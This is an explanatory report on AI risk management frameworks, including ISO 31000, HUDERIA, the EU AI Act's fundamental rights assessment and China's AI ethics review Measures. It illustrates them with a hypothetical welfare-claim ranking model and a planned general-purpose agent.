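# Risk management frameworks for advanced AI that combine ethics and law

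## What these frameworks are and why they must judge risks early

A risk management framework for AI is a set procedure for finding how an AI system could hurt people, judging how serious each risk is, reducing it and monitoring the results, with named people responsible for each step. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have used such procedures for decades, and standards bodies began publishing versions for AI around 2023. In the AI versions, ethics provides the basis for deciding what deserves protection, and law provides the power to enforce the procedure. The people who apply these frameworks often have to judge a system that nobody has built yet, a difficulty that airlines mostly avoid.

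### Harm, hazard, risk and uncertainty

Harm is injury or loss, such as a family losing its home because a benefit payment came late. A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as a scoring error that pushes urgent claims down a queue. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

That definition of risk follows ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety aspects in standards. ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including positive effects. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take their stages from ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority on content, because they argue that safety work should put harm to people first. Under ISO 31000, an organisation can "treat" a risk by transferring it to someone else. A welfare agency could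 therefore treat its risk of lawsuits by buying insurance, which would leave claimants no better off. Ziosi and colleagues count only measures that make harm less likely or less severe.

Uncertainty means that nobody can reliably estimate a risk's likelihood, its severity or both. The OECD blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, December 2026) gives the example of cyberattacks. We may know that advanced AI can help with certain hacking tasks but have no estimate of how many more attacks an economy will suffer or how much worse they will be.

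Two hypothetical cases, with illustrative numbers, help distinguish these terms. In Case A, which mostly involves risk, a public agency uses a model to rank welfare claims so that caseworkers see the most urgent ones first. The model does only this job, on one kind of form, for one office. In Case B, which mostly involves uncertainty, a developer plans a general-purpose agent more capable than any yet released. The agent, which has not been trained yet, will take instructions in ordinary language, operate software and work for days without supervision. Its customers will decide what to use it for.

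### The standard cycle

ISO (2018), the International Organization for Standardization, wrote ISO 31000 for any organisation in any sector, and since October 2024 has listed it for revision. The steps in ISO's *Risk management* (2018) come in a fixed order, and Case A passes through them without much trouble:

1. Set the scope and the criteria. The agency writes down what the model is for, whom it affects and how much harm it would accept. Suppose it decides that at most 50 urgent claims a year may land in the slow queue.
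2. Identify the risks. Staff notice that the model learned from old decisions, and that claimants who write poor English describe emergencies in words the old files rarely contain.
3. Analyse them. On last year's files the model misplaces 2% of urgent claims. With 10,000 urgent claims a year that makes 200 households, each waiting about three months for money.
4. Evaluate the result against the criteria. 200 is more than 50, so the agency cannot go ahead as things stand.
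5. Treat the risk. The agency adds a rule that sends any claim mentioning eviction straight to a person, and a second test gives 40 misplaced claims. Those 40 are the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards are in place.
6. Monitor and review. Caseworkers sample the slow queue every month, and the head of the service reopens the assessment if the count climbs or the form changes.

Record-keeping and consultation with the people affected happen alongside all six. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, groups the same work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

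The cycle does not determine why the limit should be 50. The agency could have followed the same procedure with a limit of 5 or 500 and reached a different answer at step 4. Choosing 50 involves a judgement about what the agency owes to people who need money quickly, and that judgement has to come from outside the procedure.

Case B stalls at the first step because the developer cannot say what the agent is for. At the third step, the developer has no files from last year. In the OECD post, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé name the general obstacles: little historical evidence, capabilities that change quickly, and systems that do not always behave in use as they did in controlled tests. The developer can still enter a likelihood on the form, but it would be a guess, and a reader could not distinguish it from the agency's measured 2%.

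### Weak AI, strong AI and standards for narrow systems

Policy writing often divides AI into weak and strong. The terms come from the philosopher John Searle, who meant something different by them. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he used them for two claims about computers. Weak AI is the claim that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses precisely. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle had no objection to weak AI and set out to refute strong AI.

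In Searle's Chinese room argument, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the shapes and pass out other shapes. With good enough rules, his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer does the same thing, so running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding. Some critics gave what is called the systems reply, that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply do not accept this, and the dispute is still open.

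Risk management does not need to settle whether a machine can have a mind. In Searle's thought experiment, the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so a machine could outperform people at everything and still have no mind in Searle's sense. A working plan for a burglary is just as useful to the burglar whether or not the machine that wrote it has a mind. Whether a machine could ever bear legal responsibility is a separate question, which belongs with the assignment of duties. Policy writers have therefore come to use the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" to describe performance. Weak or narrow AI now usually means a system built for a bounded task, like the model in Case A, and strong AI means a system that matches or exceeds people across most tasks.

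Today's general-purpose agents fit neither label well. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee TC260, describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, with better long-range planning, tool use and coordination across applications. That is more than a bounded task, but "strong" implies a general level of ability that can be measured and compared with a person's, and these systems are better at some things than others. Their ability also varies with the setup. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier system can do depends on the context, the prompt, the tools connected to it and the other systems around it, so the same model may be harmless in a chat window and dangerous when it has access to a command line. The terms "general-purpose model" and "frontier model" are plainer and fit better. A general-purpose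 model can do many different tasks and go into many products, and a frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time.

The labels matter because the standards do not work for both kinds of system. Ziosi and colleagues find that most AI-specific risk management standards address narrow systems, including two of the main ones, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management and ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems. General-purpose models cause problems from the planning stage. An assessor has to state the intended use, but these models have no short list of uses, and most organisations do not work through possible misuses systematically. The assessor also has to draw a boundary around the system and identify its producer and user, but a company that retrains a purchased model for its own business is both. Classification schemes, which should save time, assume that a system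 belongs in one category, while a general-purpose model may fit several. Listing the people affected is manageable for a system used in a welfare office, but the list has no obvious limit for a model that can be used anywhere.

Ziosi and colleagues list ten open problems for the planning stage alone. Five are conflicts with established risk management, and five are failures to implement agreed practice. They attribute none to a lack of scientific consensus, so better science alone would not fix this first step of the cycle for Case B. Someone has to redesign the step or properly implement the agreed practice.

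The paper is a literature review and deliberately proposes no solutions. Its central finding needs qualifying because the bodies that write guidance have partly caught up since 2023. Both ISO standards are dated that year, after chatbots had reached the public, though committees had drafted most of the text earlier. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024, and TC260 attached a separate risk management framework for agents to its 2026 text. The gap is widest in the formal international standards, which take the longest to change.

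### What ethics and law each supply

Ethics supplies reasons and values. It can explain why three months without money is worse for a household with no savings, and why the agency in Case A owes claimants an explanation, but it cannot force the agency to give one. Law supplies duties, powers and sanctions. A regulator may demand the agency's records, and a court may order it to pay compensation. Without ethics, it is hard to decide which legal duties are worth having, particularly for a system like Case B that no legislature had in mind. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find both elements in the word "responsible", which can refer to proper behaviour in a given setting (the ethical sense) or to who answers for what (a matter of roles). A framework needs both, since a principle tends to go unenforced when no one is assigned to uphold it.

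AI developers are subject to existing law even without AI-specific statutes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the prosecution of Robert Morris, the student whose self-copying program disrupted the early internet in 1988. Where rules are missing or unclear, oversight falls largely to the courts, which apply tort, criminal and contract law. But courts mostly act after the damage is done, which would be too late for some of the harms people fear from Case B.

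Soft law, which lies between ethics and law, consists of principles, codes and standards that guide conduct but are not legally binding in themselves. Examples include ISO 31000 and the Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications, which TC260 released in May 2026 and the World Internet Conference (2026) describes as a "principle-based and reference technical document". Soft law can acquire force indirectly. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark, which regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. A company that ignores the framework therefore takes a risk, even though it breaks no rule.

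Four instruments come up often in this field, two of which are legally binding. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sorts uses of AI by level of risk and adds separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the voluntary EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out ten commitments that providers of the most capable models can sign to show that they comply with the Act. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version in three years, classifies AI risks and recommends technical and organisational measures against them.

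### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the standard reason not to wait until Case B exists and then assess it as the agency assessed Case A. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can change a technology cheaply early in its life, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify the change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him on this point: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

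AI presents both halves of the dilemma. Policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait for proof that may arrive after the harm, a choice the OECD post calls the evidence dilemma. Meanwhile, AI is becoming entrenched. The same post reports that the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. Law also faces the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change.

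Societies have controlled technology better than the dilemma, taken literally, would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that control requires both knowledge of the risk and the capacity to act on it, and compares the two across some forty years of cases. In civil aviation and nuclear power, knowledge was poor because disasters are rare and the systems complicated. Capacity made up for this, because competent organisations ran a limited number of standardised facilities and engineers built in many layers of backup. In the early 1970s, when some biologists feared that gene-splicing experiments might release something catastrophic, researchers halted the work while experts assessed it, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The article concedes that the good outcome may have been luck.

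The hardest risks to manage are those that are both poorly understood and poorly controlled, and the article places AI in this group with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. "AI" covers many different activities whose risks depend on how people use them, so a rule aimed at all of them will cover too much or too little. Frontier AI only partly fits this description because a small number of companies train the most capable models, which makes it more like reactors than smartphones. This makes control easier only while the developer holds the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can make copies that nobody can recall.

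*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two usual responses to this problem: keep regulation flexible enough to follow what people learn, or study possible futures early. Critics of the EU AI Act think it isn't flexible enough. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025), which is mainly about quantum technology, objects to fixed categories that presume people can define and contain risk in advance. The objection has some force against any list drawn up before the systems exist, though the Act lets the European Commission amend its list of high-risk uses.

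Collingridge's advice was closer to engineering than to forecasting. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted decisions that people can correct, several technical options kept open at once, many small units rather than a few huge ones, and systems whose performance suffers little from error. The agency in Case A can follow most of this by trying the model in one office and keeping the caseworkers who know how to rank claims by hand. If it lets them go in the first year, it will be unable to return to ranking by hand when the errors come to light in the third. The developer in Case B can do the equivalent by releasing the agent in stages, starting with a few customers, keeping the weights private, and naming a person who can withdraw the agent. It can arrange all of that before anyone knows what the agent can do, and can do so easily because no customer depends on it yet.

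## Turning ethical principles and rights into questions an assessor can answer

The welfare agency in Case A set its limit at 50 misplaced urgent claims a year, a number it had to find outside the standard cycle. It also had to decide what to count, and could have chosen claimants who never learned that a model had ranked them, or claimants who could not get a mistake corrected. Such choices come from values like fairness and dignity, which are too general to check directly. An assessor can settle a question only if the answer could be "no" and someone can produce the evidence.

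### From a value to a question

In Case A, a tester can't directly check whether "the model should be fair" has been met, so the assessor starts by describing who loses what when fairness fails. A claimant waits three months for money because she writes poor English, and she may lose her home. The assessor then turns that harm into a question about this system: does the model send urgent claims to the slow queue more often when the claimant writes poor English? For evidence, caseworkers who have not seen the model's ranking reread a sample of last year's files and mark the urgent ones, and an analyst compares the model's error rates for claimants who write poor English and those who don't.

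A value loses some of its meaning when translated into a question. Fairness might also mean that every claimant has the same chance to explain her situation, or that people with a professional adviser gain no advantage over people without one. An error rate measures neither. The assessor can limit the loss by writing several questions for each value and accepting documents and interviews as evidence for some of them, so that the assessment isn't restricted to what the agency can already count.

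Chinese guidelines on AI research in medical imaging, published in August 2026, also attach specific tasks to each of their principles, which include safety, fairness and privacy (Liu, 2026, *From Advocating Principles to Detailed Guidance*). Researchers must repeat their tests across different devices, hospitals and populations, because a model that reads scans well in one hospital may fail on another's machines. They must also give patients a way to withdraw permission to use their data. The guidelines call for "appropriate" sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy people, respectively, whom the algorithm classifies correctly), but someone still has to decide what levels are appropriate.

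### HUDERIA, a method for human rights

Human rights have an advantage over ethical principles as a starting point because governments have already agreed on a list and courts have spent decades deciding what each item means. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out a general method for assessing AI systems against these rights. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. HUDERIA covers effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. HUDERIA has no legal force, so public bodies and companies may use all, part or none of it. Its four elements are context-based risk analysis, stakeholder engagement, risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan.

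In the context analysis, a team writes down the system's purpose, its data and the people it could affect. It then looks for risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. These can be in the setting where the system will work, in its design or in the way staff will use it. In Case A, the agency might find a history of harsh decisions towards migrants, a training set with few examples of emergencies described in poor English, and caseworkers too busy to open the slow queue.

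The team next lists each possible effect on a right and makes a first estimate of its probability and severity. Following the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, HUDERIA divides severity into scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people suffer it and over what period) and reversibility (how far those people can be restored to their earlier position). In Case A the scale is high because a household may lose its home. The scope looks small, at 40 households a year after the agency's fix. The agency can reverse much of the harm by paying arrears, but it cannot give back a flat that the landlord has let to someone else.

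Scope also depends on whose claims the 40 are. HUDERIA uses "level of exposure" for the proportion of a group that a system harms. Its example is close to Case A, since it says that people of low socio-economic status may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits. Suppose that 1,000 of the agency's 10,000 urgent claims come from people who write poor English, and that 24 of the 40 misplaced claims are theirs. The model then misplaces 2.4% of their urgent claims and less than 0.2% of everyone else's. The agency has a discrimination problem even though the total is within its limit of 50.

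The Council of Europe lets teams choose how to combine scale, scope, reversibility and probability. They may use numerical scores, a matrix or written rules, but the Council advises them to account for grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many. Seriousness scores are value judgements, and a team that multiplies them by headcount could easily rank a one-day delay for ten thousand people above one family's eviction.

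The context analysis ends with triage. Systems with little effect on rights need no further assessment, and some projects should stop altogether. HUDERIA offers "zero questions" to help decide whether to stop a project by testing whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem at all. The assessor considers whether existing methods would do better, whether the data are good enough, whether the organisation has the staff to manage the risks, and whether someone could misuse the system or put it to another purpose. The Council lists two separate grounds on which a project can fail at this stage. Its risks may outweigh its benefits, or its use may be incompatible with human rights.

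Stakeholder engagement brings in people outside the team. The team identifies the groups with a stake in the system, considers how its members' own backgrounds limit what they notice, sets objectives, chooses a method and carries it out. The agency in Case A needs the middle steps. Its safeguard sends any claim that mentions eviction to a caseworker, but a welfare adviser could have pointed out that some claimants write "landlord put us out Friday" and never use the word "eviction". Teams working alone tend to miss such people. In Zhang (2026), *AI and Ethics*, the medical historian Zhang Daqing argues that older people and those with little digital access have no real part in making the rules for medical AI or in holding anyone to account under them. HUDERIA lets each team decide whether to do stakeholder engagement.

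In the impact assessment, the team then revisits the first estimates using what it has learned. It also considers cumulative effects, such as those on a family when the housing and tax offices use similar models. In the mitigation plan, the team ranks the harms by severity and probability, giving priority to those that delay would make harder to reverse. The team also takes legal obligations into account and, where appropriate, sets up a way for people to obtain a remedy. Reviews follow when the system or its surroundings change.

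As of the toolkit's April 2026 edition, the Council had not yet produced its detailed guidance on roles and responsibilities or its resources for stakeholder engagement, which an inexperienced agency would probably need most.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council also has a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which requires its parties to have a framework for managing risks and impacts. They may use HUDERIA for this, but it is not an official interpretation of the treaty.

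The convention was not yet in force in late October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* then listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three member states must still ratify.

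Even if the convention were in force, it would bind private companies unevenly, because each party may apply the convention's principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose direct application and Ukraine opted for other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles to private actors through its AI Act.

### The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment

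Article 27 of the AI Act turns part of this work into a legal duty. It falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, and applies to most uses on the Act's high-risk list. Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out the assessment, as must firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They have to do it before first use. If Case A's model counts as high-risk, the agency must describe:

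- the process in which it will use the model
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people whom the model is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking account of what the model's provider has disclosed
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints.

The agency then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, using a template that the EU's AI Office must supply. The agency must update the assessment when the facts change. It can build on an earlier data protection impact assessment that covers some of the same issues.

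The list overlaps heavily with HUDERIA but omits some of HUDERIA's harder requirements. Article 27 does not oblige the agency to consult claimants, to measure severity by reversibility, or to consider whether it should use a model at all. It also requires notification rather than approval. The agency could report the 2.4% error rate accurately, describe its complaints desk and go ahead, and it would have complied with Article 27, though other law, including discrimination law, might still stop it.

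### China's ethics review Measures

China has gone further towards making ethical assessment a condition of AI work. Ten government bodies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued trial Measures on AI ethics review in spring 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026) dates their adoption to 20 March, after a consultation that began in August 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial translation of the full text.

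The Measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies are responsible for reviewing their own work. The Measures tie the duty to set up an ethics committee to general rules on science ethics from 2023, available in English as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under those rules, organisations in AI, medicine and the life sciences must have a committee if their research touches ethically sensitive areas, while other organisations may choose. An organisation without a suitable committee must take its project to an outside service centre. Geopolitechs' commentary differs from the rules in describing a committee as compulsory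 for all four types of organisation.

A committee has at least seven members, including experts in AI, ethics and law, and people from outside the organisation. At least five must attend a meeting, and a decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present.

The person in charge of a project applies with a file in three parts. The plan describes the purpose, funding, staff, algorithms, data sources, test methods, expected products, fields of use and intended users. A risk assessment follows, with measures for prevention, monitoring and emergencies. The applicant also signs a commitment to research ethics and integrity. Reviewers then examine six matters:

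1. Human well-being: whether the work has scientific and social value, and whether its risks are in reasonable balance with its benefits.
2. Fairness: whether the team chose its training data sensibly and took steps against bias, discrimination and exploitation by algorithm.
3. Controllability: whether the system copes with open environments, extreme situations and interference, and whether users can intervene in its operation.
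4. Transparency: whether the team reasonably discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks, and uses effective means to make it explainable.
5. Accountability: whether logs record enough about data, algorithms and models to trace what happened at each stage.
6. Privacy: whether the team protects personal data well enough during collection, storage, use and research.

These are closer to checkable questions than "be fair" or "respect privacy", though words such as "reasonable" and "enough" leave the committee a lot to decide. The choice of values is also political. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which introduces the 2025 draft, describes one of the committees' tasks as confirming that technology does not undermine the Communist Party-led social order. A European assessor who started from freedom of expression could want the opposite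 answer to the same question about influence on public opinion.

The committee has 30 days from accepting an application to approve it, approve it with changes or reject it, with extensions for complex cases. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal, and if the grounds are sufficient, the committee decides again within seven. Two members can handle a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. Emergency reviews should take no more than 72 hours. After approval, the committee generally reviews the project at least every 12 months and can suspend or end the work.

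Some projects need a second opinion from outside. The list has three entries:

- systems merging humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications able to influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations involving safety or health risks.

Once the committee has approved a listed project, a provincial or central authority convenes a panel of at least five specialists in the field, with experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the original committee may not sit on the panel. The panel generally reports within 30 days, again by a two-thirds majority, and the committee bases its final decision on that report. Follow-up reviews then take place at least every six months.

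### How the Measures give ethics review legal force

Developers are usually free to ignore ethics codes, but the Measures are backed by the 2023 rules, which already prohibit starting a covered project without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, or forging documents to get approval. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China, notes that the Measures have no penalties of their own. Authorities punish violations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Committee members can also face penalties for favouritism or neglect of duty.

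Organisations must register their committees and listed projects on a national platform within 30 days and report on both every year, which gives the authorities records to check.

Providers of recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI in China already face registration, filing or approval procedures. Where such a procedure includes ethical requirements, the project may skip the outside expert re-examination. The exemption does not mention the committee's own review, so that review still applies. Geopolitechs' commentary says companies must also submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but no article in its translation contains that requirement.

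The ministry began testing the system almost at once. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) describes a notice of 9 May 2026 that asked each province to nominate one or two cities for a trial from 1 June to 30 November. The pilot was to produce more than five standards and a database of risk cases, and provincial authorities were to conduct at least three expert reviews. Jiang's *MIIT Is Organising AI Ethics Reviews in Several Cities* (2026) reports that the ministry said on 26 August that work was under way in several cities. The ministry did not say how many projects had been approved, changed or rejected. The cities will report after the trial ends, so there is no evidence yet on whether the reviews altered any project. Their reports will need careful reading, because the ministry has promised recognition, preferential policies and funding to places that perform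 well.

### Whether rights can be weighed against benefits

All three instruments assess damage to a right by its likelihood and severity. China's reviewers and HUDERIA's users then weigh the risks against the benefits. Some legal scholars think this misdescribes what a right is.

Case A shows why. Suppose that caseworkers ranking claims by hand misplaced 90 urgent claims a year, 9 from people who write poor English and 81 from everyone else, at the same rate for both groups. With the model, the figures would be 24 and 16. Fifty fewer households would wait for their money each year, but among those who write poor English, 15 more would wait. Someone who only adds up the harm would use the model. A claimant who writes poor English could reply that she still has a right to equal treatment, even if other people's claims now move faster.

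In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argued that regulators who treat AI harms as risks tend to fix a technology so that people can use it, though sometimes nobody should use it at all. Risk regulation handles measurable problems best and struggles with harms such as loss of dignity. It can also present a policy choice as a technical one. It does little to compensate people who get hurt, and the versions common in AI law lack the feedback of lawsuits, from which companies learn what their mistakes cost.

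The AI Act and HUDERIA partly answer the objection about refusing to use a technology. The Act bans some practices outright, and HUDERIA allows a team to abandon a system as incompatible with human rights, whatever its benefits. Lawsuits also have limits, since a claimant may never discover that a model put her in the slow queue. Assessment is harder to defend on compensation, because Article 27 requires the agency to plan for complaints, which is much less than paying for a lost home.

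Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the EU promised trustworthy AI but treated AI as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. They reviewed research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, and concluded that this notion of trust is too simple and that the law may not produce the promised trust. People could trust poor systems or distrust good ones. In Case A, a claimant might accept the error rate and still distrust an agency that never gave her a hearing.

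A defender of the Act could fairly argue that it needs a risk test, because inspectors need something they can check and no statute can order people to feel trust. But that argument does not justify calling whatever passes the test "trustworthy".

Rights law also allows some weighing, so the disagreement is smaller than it first looks. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no balancing. For most others, European courts apply a proportionality test. A public body that limits a right needs a legitimate aim, a measure that serves the aim, no less harmful way to achieve it, and a fair balance overall. A simple comparison of totals leaves out the search for a less harmful way. If the agency could keep the model and have caseworkers read every claim written in poor English, it would retain most of the gain without putting the burden on one group. It would then have no good justification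 for running the model unaided, even though the model saves 50 households from delay.

An agency can also violate a right without causing measurable harm. The model may rank a claimant correctly, and she may receive her money on time, even though the agency used her medical history without permission. An assessor can record such violations and count how often they happen. The severity score will not help much, since she lost nothing the agency could pay back.

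### Whether self-review becomes a formality

Under HUDERIA, Article 27 and China's Measures, the organisation that wants to use or build the system does most of the assessing. It knows the system best but also has the most to gain from a favourable answer. A committee whose members work for the applicant may learn to ask for better paperwork when it should ask for a different system.

Medicine in China has more experience with ethics committees than the AI industry does, with mixed results. Liu Junrong, who directs a humanities institute at Guangzhou Medical University, told Zhang that committees vary widely in ability and need specialists or independent advisers because their members cannot know every new field. He also warned that researchers must actually follow the approved plan, not just appear to. This is one expert's judgement about hospitals, without figures, but AI committees will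 also struggle to find people who understand both the technology and the ethics.

Software may fill some of the gap. CCTV News's *Ethics and Rules in Concert* (2026) reports that the developers of Yijian 2.0, an AI system for ethics review, extended it in July 2026 from basic research to AI projects, chiefly in medicine. Such a tool could help a small hospital spot a missing consent form. It could also make it easier to treat review as a formality, if applicants use AI to write their files and committees use AI to approve them.

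China's rules offer some protection against this through outside committee members, personal penalties and expert re-examination of listed projects. A service centre may not both review and re-examine the same project. But for projects not on the list, the organisation's own committee usually makes the final decision. Under Article 27, an outside authority at least receives the result. HUDERIA encourages organisations to publish their findings but leaves the decision to them. The most useful way to test any of these systems would be to count the projects that reviewers rejected or substantially changed, and to track what happened to them afterwards.

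The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found the law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which drew on ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. Several regulators each deal with some AI harms, but no single body coordinates them, and people who are harmed may have no way to obtain redress. The committee called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions.

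The committee also objected that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are poorly placed to spot the risks. Article 27 has a similar weakness, since the deployer writes the assessment but depends on the provider for much of what goes into it. The committee's answer was to place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

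### The questions applied to both cases

The table applies questions drawn from the three instruments to both cases. The answers for Case A are illustrative, and Case B is at the planning stage, before training.

| Question | Case A: ranking welfare claims | Case B: planned general-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Would an existing method do better? | Hand-ranking misplaces 90 urgent claims a year and the model 40 | No answer until a customer chooses a task |
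| Whom could the system affect? | Everyone who claims from this office | No complete list is possible |
| Does it treat groups equally? | No: it misplaces 2.4% of urgent claims from people who write poor English and under 0.2% of others | The developer can plan tests for known tasks, but has no results |
| Can a person intervene? | Yes: a caseworker can move any claim | The developer can design a stop control, but cannot yet show that it works |
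| Can people learn why they got a result? | Yes, if the agency sends the main reasons with each decision | Unknown: the agent's reasons may be hard to recover after days of work |
| Does it protect privacy? | Yes: it reads only the claim form | The developer can answer for its training data, but not for data the agent meets in use |
| Can anyone reverse the harm? | The agency can repay money but cannot restore a lost home | No answer while the harm is unknown |

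The agency can act on these answers by sending claims written in poor English to caseworkers, asking welfare advisers which words the eviction rule misses, and running the comparison again. It might also find that checking for poor English requires another model, which would have its own errors. That would raise a new question, but the agency could answer it using last year's files.

The developer in Case B can mainly answer questions about its own conduct. It knows where its data come from, who is responsible for the project, what its logs will record and which tests it intends to run. In the Chinese application file, it can describe fields of use and intended users only in terms so broad that they exclude nobody. Expert re-examination would probably apply, since a highly capable agent could influence public opinion and might make decisions in dangerous settings, but the panel would have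 the same incomplete file. Article 27 would not apply to the developer unless it also deployed the agent in one of the covered uses. A welfare office that later bought the agent to rank claims might have to carry out an assessment, but by then the design would be hard to change.

An assessor should therefore accept "unknown" as an answer but attach a condition to it. For the stop control, the developer could promise a test after training and before any customer gets access, with a named person who must see the result. A review after six months would be too late if the agent reached customers in the second month. Some unknowns will remain, because no test after training can identify everyone a general-purpose agent might affect. In those cases, the developer can narrow the question by limiting the first release to a few uses and assessing each one much as the agency assessed its model.

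## Deciding which systems are covered

The welfare agency and the developer have so far assessed their systems voluntarily. A law has to specify who must do so, usually by defining which systems are subject to duties and leaving the rest with few or none. If the definition is too broad, inspectors spend time on low-risk systems such as spam filters, and if it is too narrow, the safety of a dangerous system depends on its maker's goodwill.

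A framework can define which systems it covers by their purpose, the computation used to train them, the size of their developer, or their capabilities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares how three existing frameworks sort risks. The AI Act grades applications by risk, NIST ties risks to the context of use, and China's Framework 3.0 separates flaws inside the technology from risks in its application and from wider effects on society. The paper treats these approaches as complementary, but a company can infer little about its position under one framework from its position under another.

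To compare the boundaries, suppose the developer in Case B plans to train its agent with 6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, earns $300 million a year and spends $2 billion a year on AI research. The agency's model in Case A takes far less computation to train, perhaps 10^17 operations.

### By use

The AI Act originally sorted systems by use into four tiers: banned practices, high-risk systems, limited-risk systems subject mostly to transparency requirements, and everything else. Most software belongs in the lowest tiers. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters, product suggestions and customer service chatbots as examples of applications with minimal rules or none.

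*The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024) calls this kind of scheme a ladder. Each rung is a class of use cases, and higher rungs have stricter governance. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed a five-rung ladder before the EU drafted its own.

A system can count as high-risk under Article 6 of the EU AI Act in two ways. It may be a product, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, if EU safety law already covers the product and requires an outside check. Or its use may appear in Annex III, which lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

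Case A doesn't fit neatly under "essential services". Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The agency's model only decides who waits, so its lawyers could argue that sorting a queue is not evaluating eligibility. Failing that, they could rely on Article 6(3), which exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they only do preparatory work for a human assessment.

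That exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's health or economic situation. Scoring the urgency of a claim looks very much like profiling, so the exemption probably would not apply. The argument about eligibility is stronger, though it would be odd if the Act did not cover a model that can lead to a family losing its home because the model played no part in the final decision. The cautious course for the agency is to treat the model as high-risk.

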